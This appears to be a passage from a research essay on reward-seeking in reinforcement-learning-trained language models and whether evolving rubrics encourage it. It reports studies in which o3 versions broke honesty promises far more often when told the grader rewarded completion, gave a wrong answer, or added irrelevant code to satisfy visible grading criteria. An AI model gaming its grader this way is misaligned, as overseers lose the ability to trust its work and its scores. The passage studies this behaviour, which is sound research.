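Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that doesn't need another judge. The learner writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. This likelihood rises as the learner learns the criteria. In all four of their runs, the likelihood closely followed the panel's marks and peaked within 100 updates of them. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, even when the panel's marks had stopped improving much earlier. If the rubric evolved, the check would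 need a fixed rubric for comparison.

### Learning what the grader wants

Feedback aimed at a learner's current mistakes also contains information about the grader. A learner penalized for putting Python code in an essay might learn to leave out irrelevant code. It might also learn to work out what the grader rewards, which is called reward-seeking. Both raise the reward, so developers can't distinguish them by score alone.

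In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test whether a model is seeking reward or only trying to do its task. They train two copies of the model on invented documents that make opposite claims about what its grader rewards. If the model is only trying to do its task, both copies should behave the same way. They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, without safety training.

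In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards completion | Broke it when told the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to follow the grader's preferences more on style, such as which quotation marks to use. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and company leaders.

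The paper also gives examples of models responding to grading criteria they could see. One version of o3, asked for an odd number, gave an even one because data attached to the request showed that a grader rewarded even numbers. Another added irrelevant code because a grading file in its workspace checked for it. Højmark and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how common the behaviour is. DR Tulu's learner never sees its rubric, so it can't read the criteria and target them directly, but it can still learn the judge's general preferences from its scores.

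The finding may not apply to every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how such a trait could spread without being rewarded directly. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a single prompt, where each answer either has the trait or doesn't, the change in the trait's frequency $T$ is

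$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\!\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)},\,T(y)\right)$$

If half the answers involve reasoning about the grader and an update makes those answers 10% more likely, their share rises from 50% to 55%. If only 1% do, the same update raises the share to 1.1%, and if none do, it stays at zero. A rubric can therefore spread reward-seeking without mentioning it, as long as some answers already show it and those answers tend to score better.

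*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* argues from a toy model that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If training is varied enough in that model, reasoning about reward can come to dominate even if it is rare at first.

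A changing rubric might add to this variety. A habit that satisfied last month's criteria may no longer score well, while guessing what the grader will reward remains useful. But DR Tulu's new criteria don't exist until the learner has finished its answers, so the learner can't know them in advance, and its best guess may be what a careful reader would want.

Højmark and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but they didn't test whether changing the criteria adds to the effect. Van der Weij and colleagues' framework could be used to measure such a pressure, but it doesn't by itself show that changing rubrics create one. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with a fixed rubric and one with an evolving rubric, and then give both the contrasting documents about their grader.
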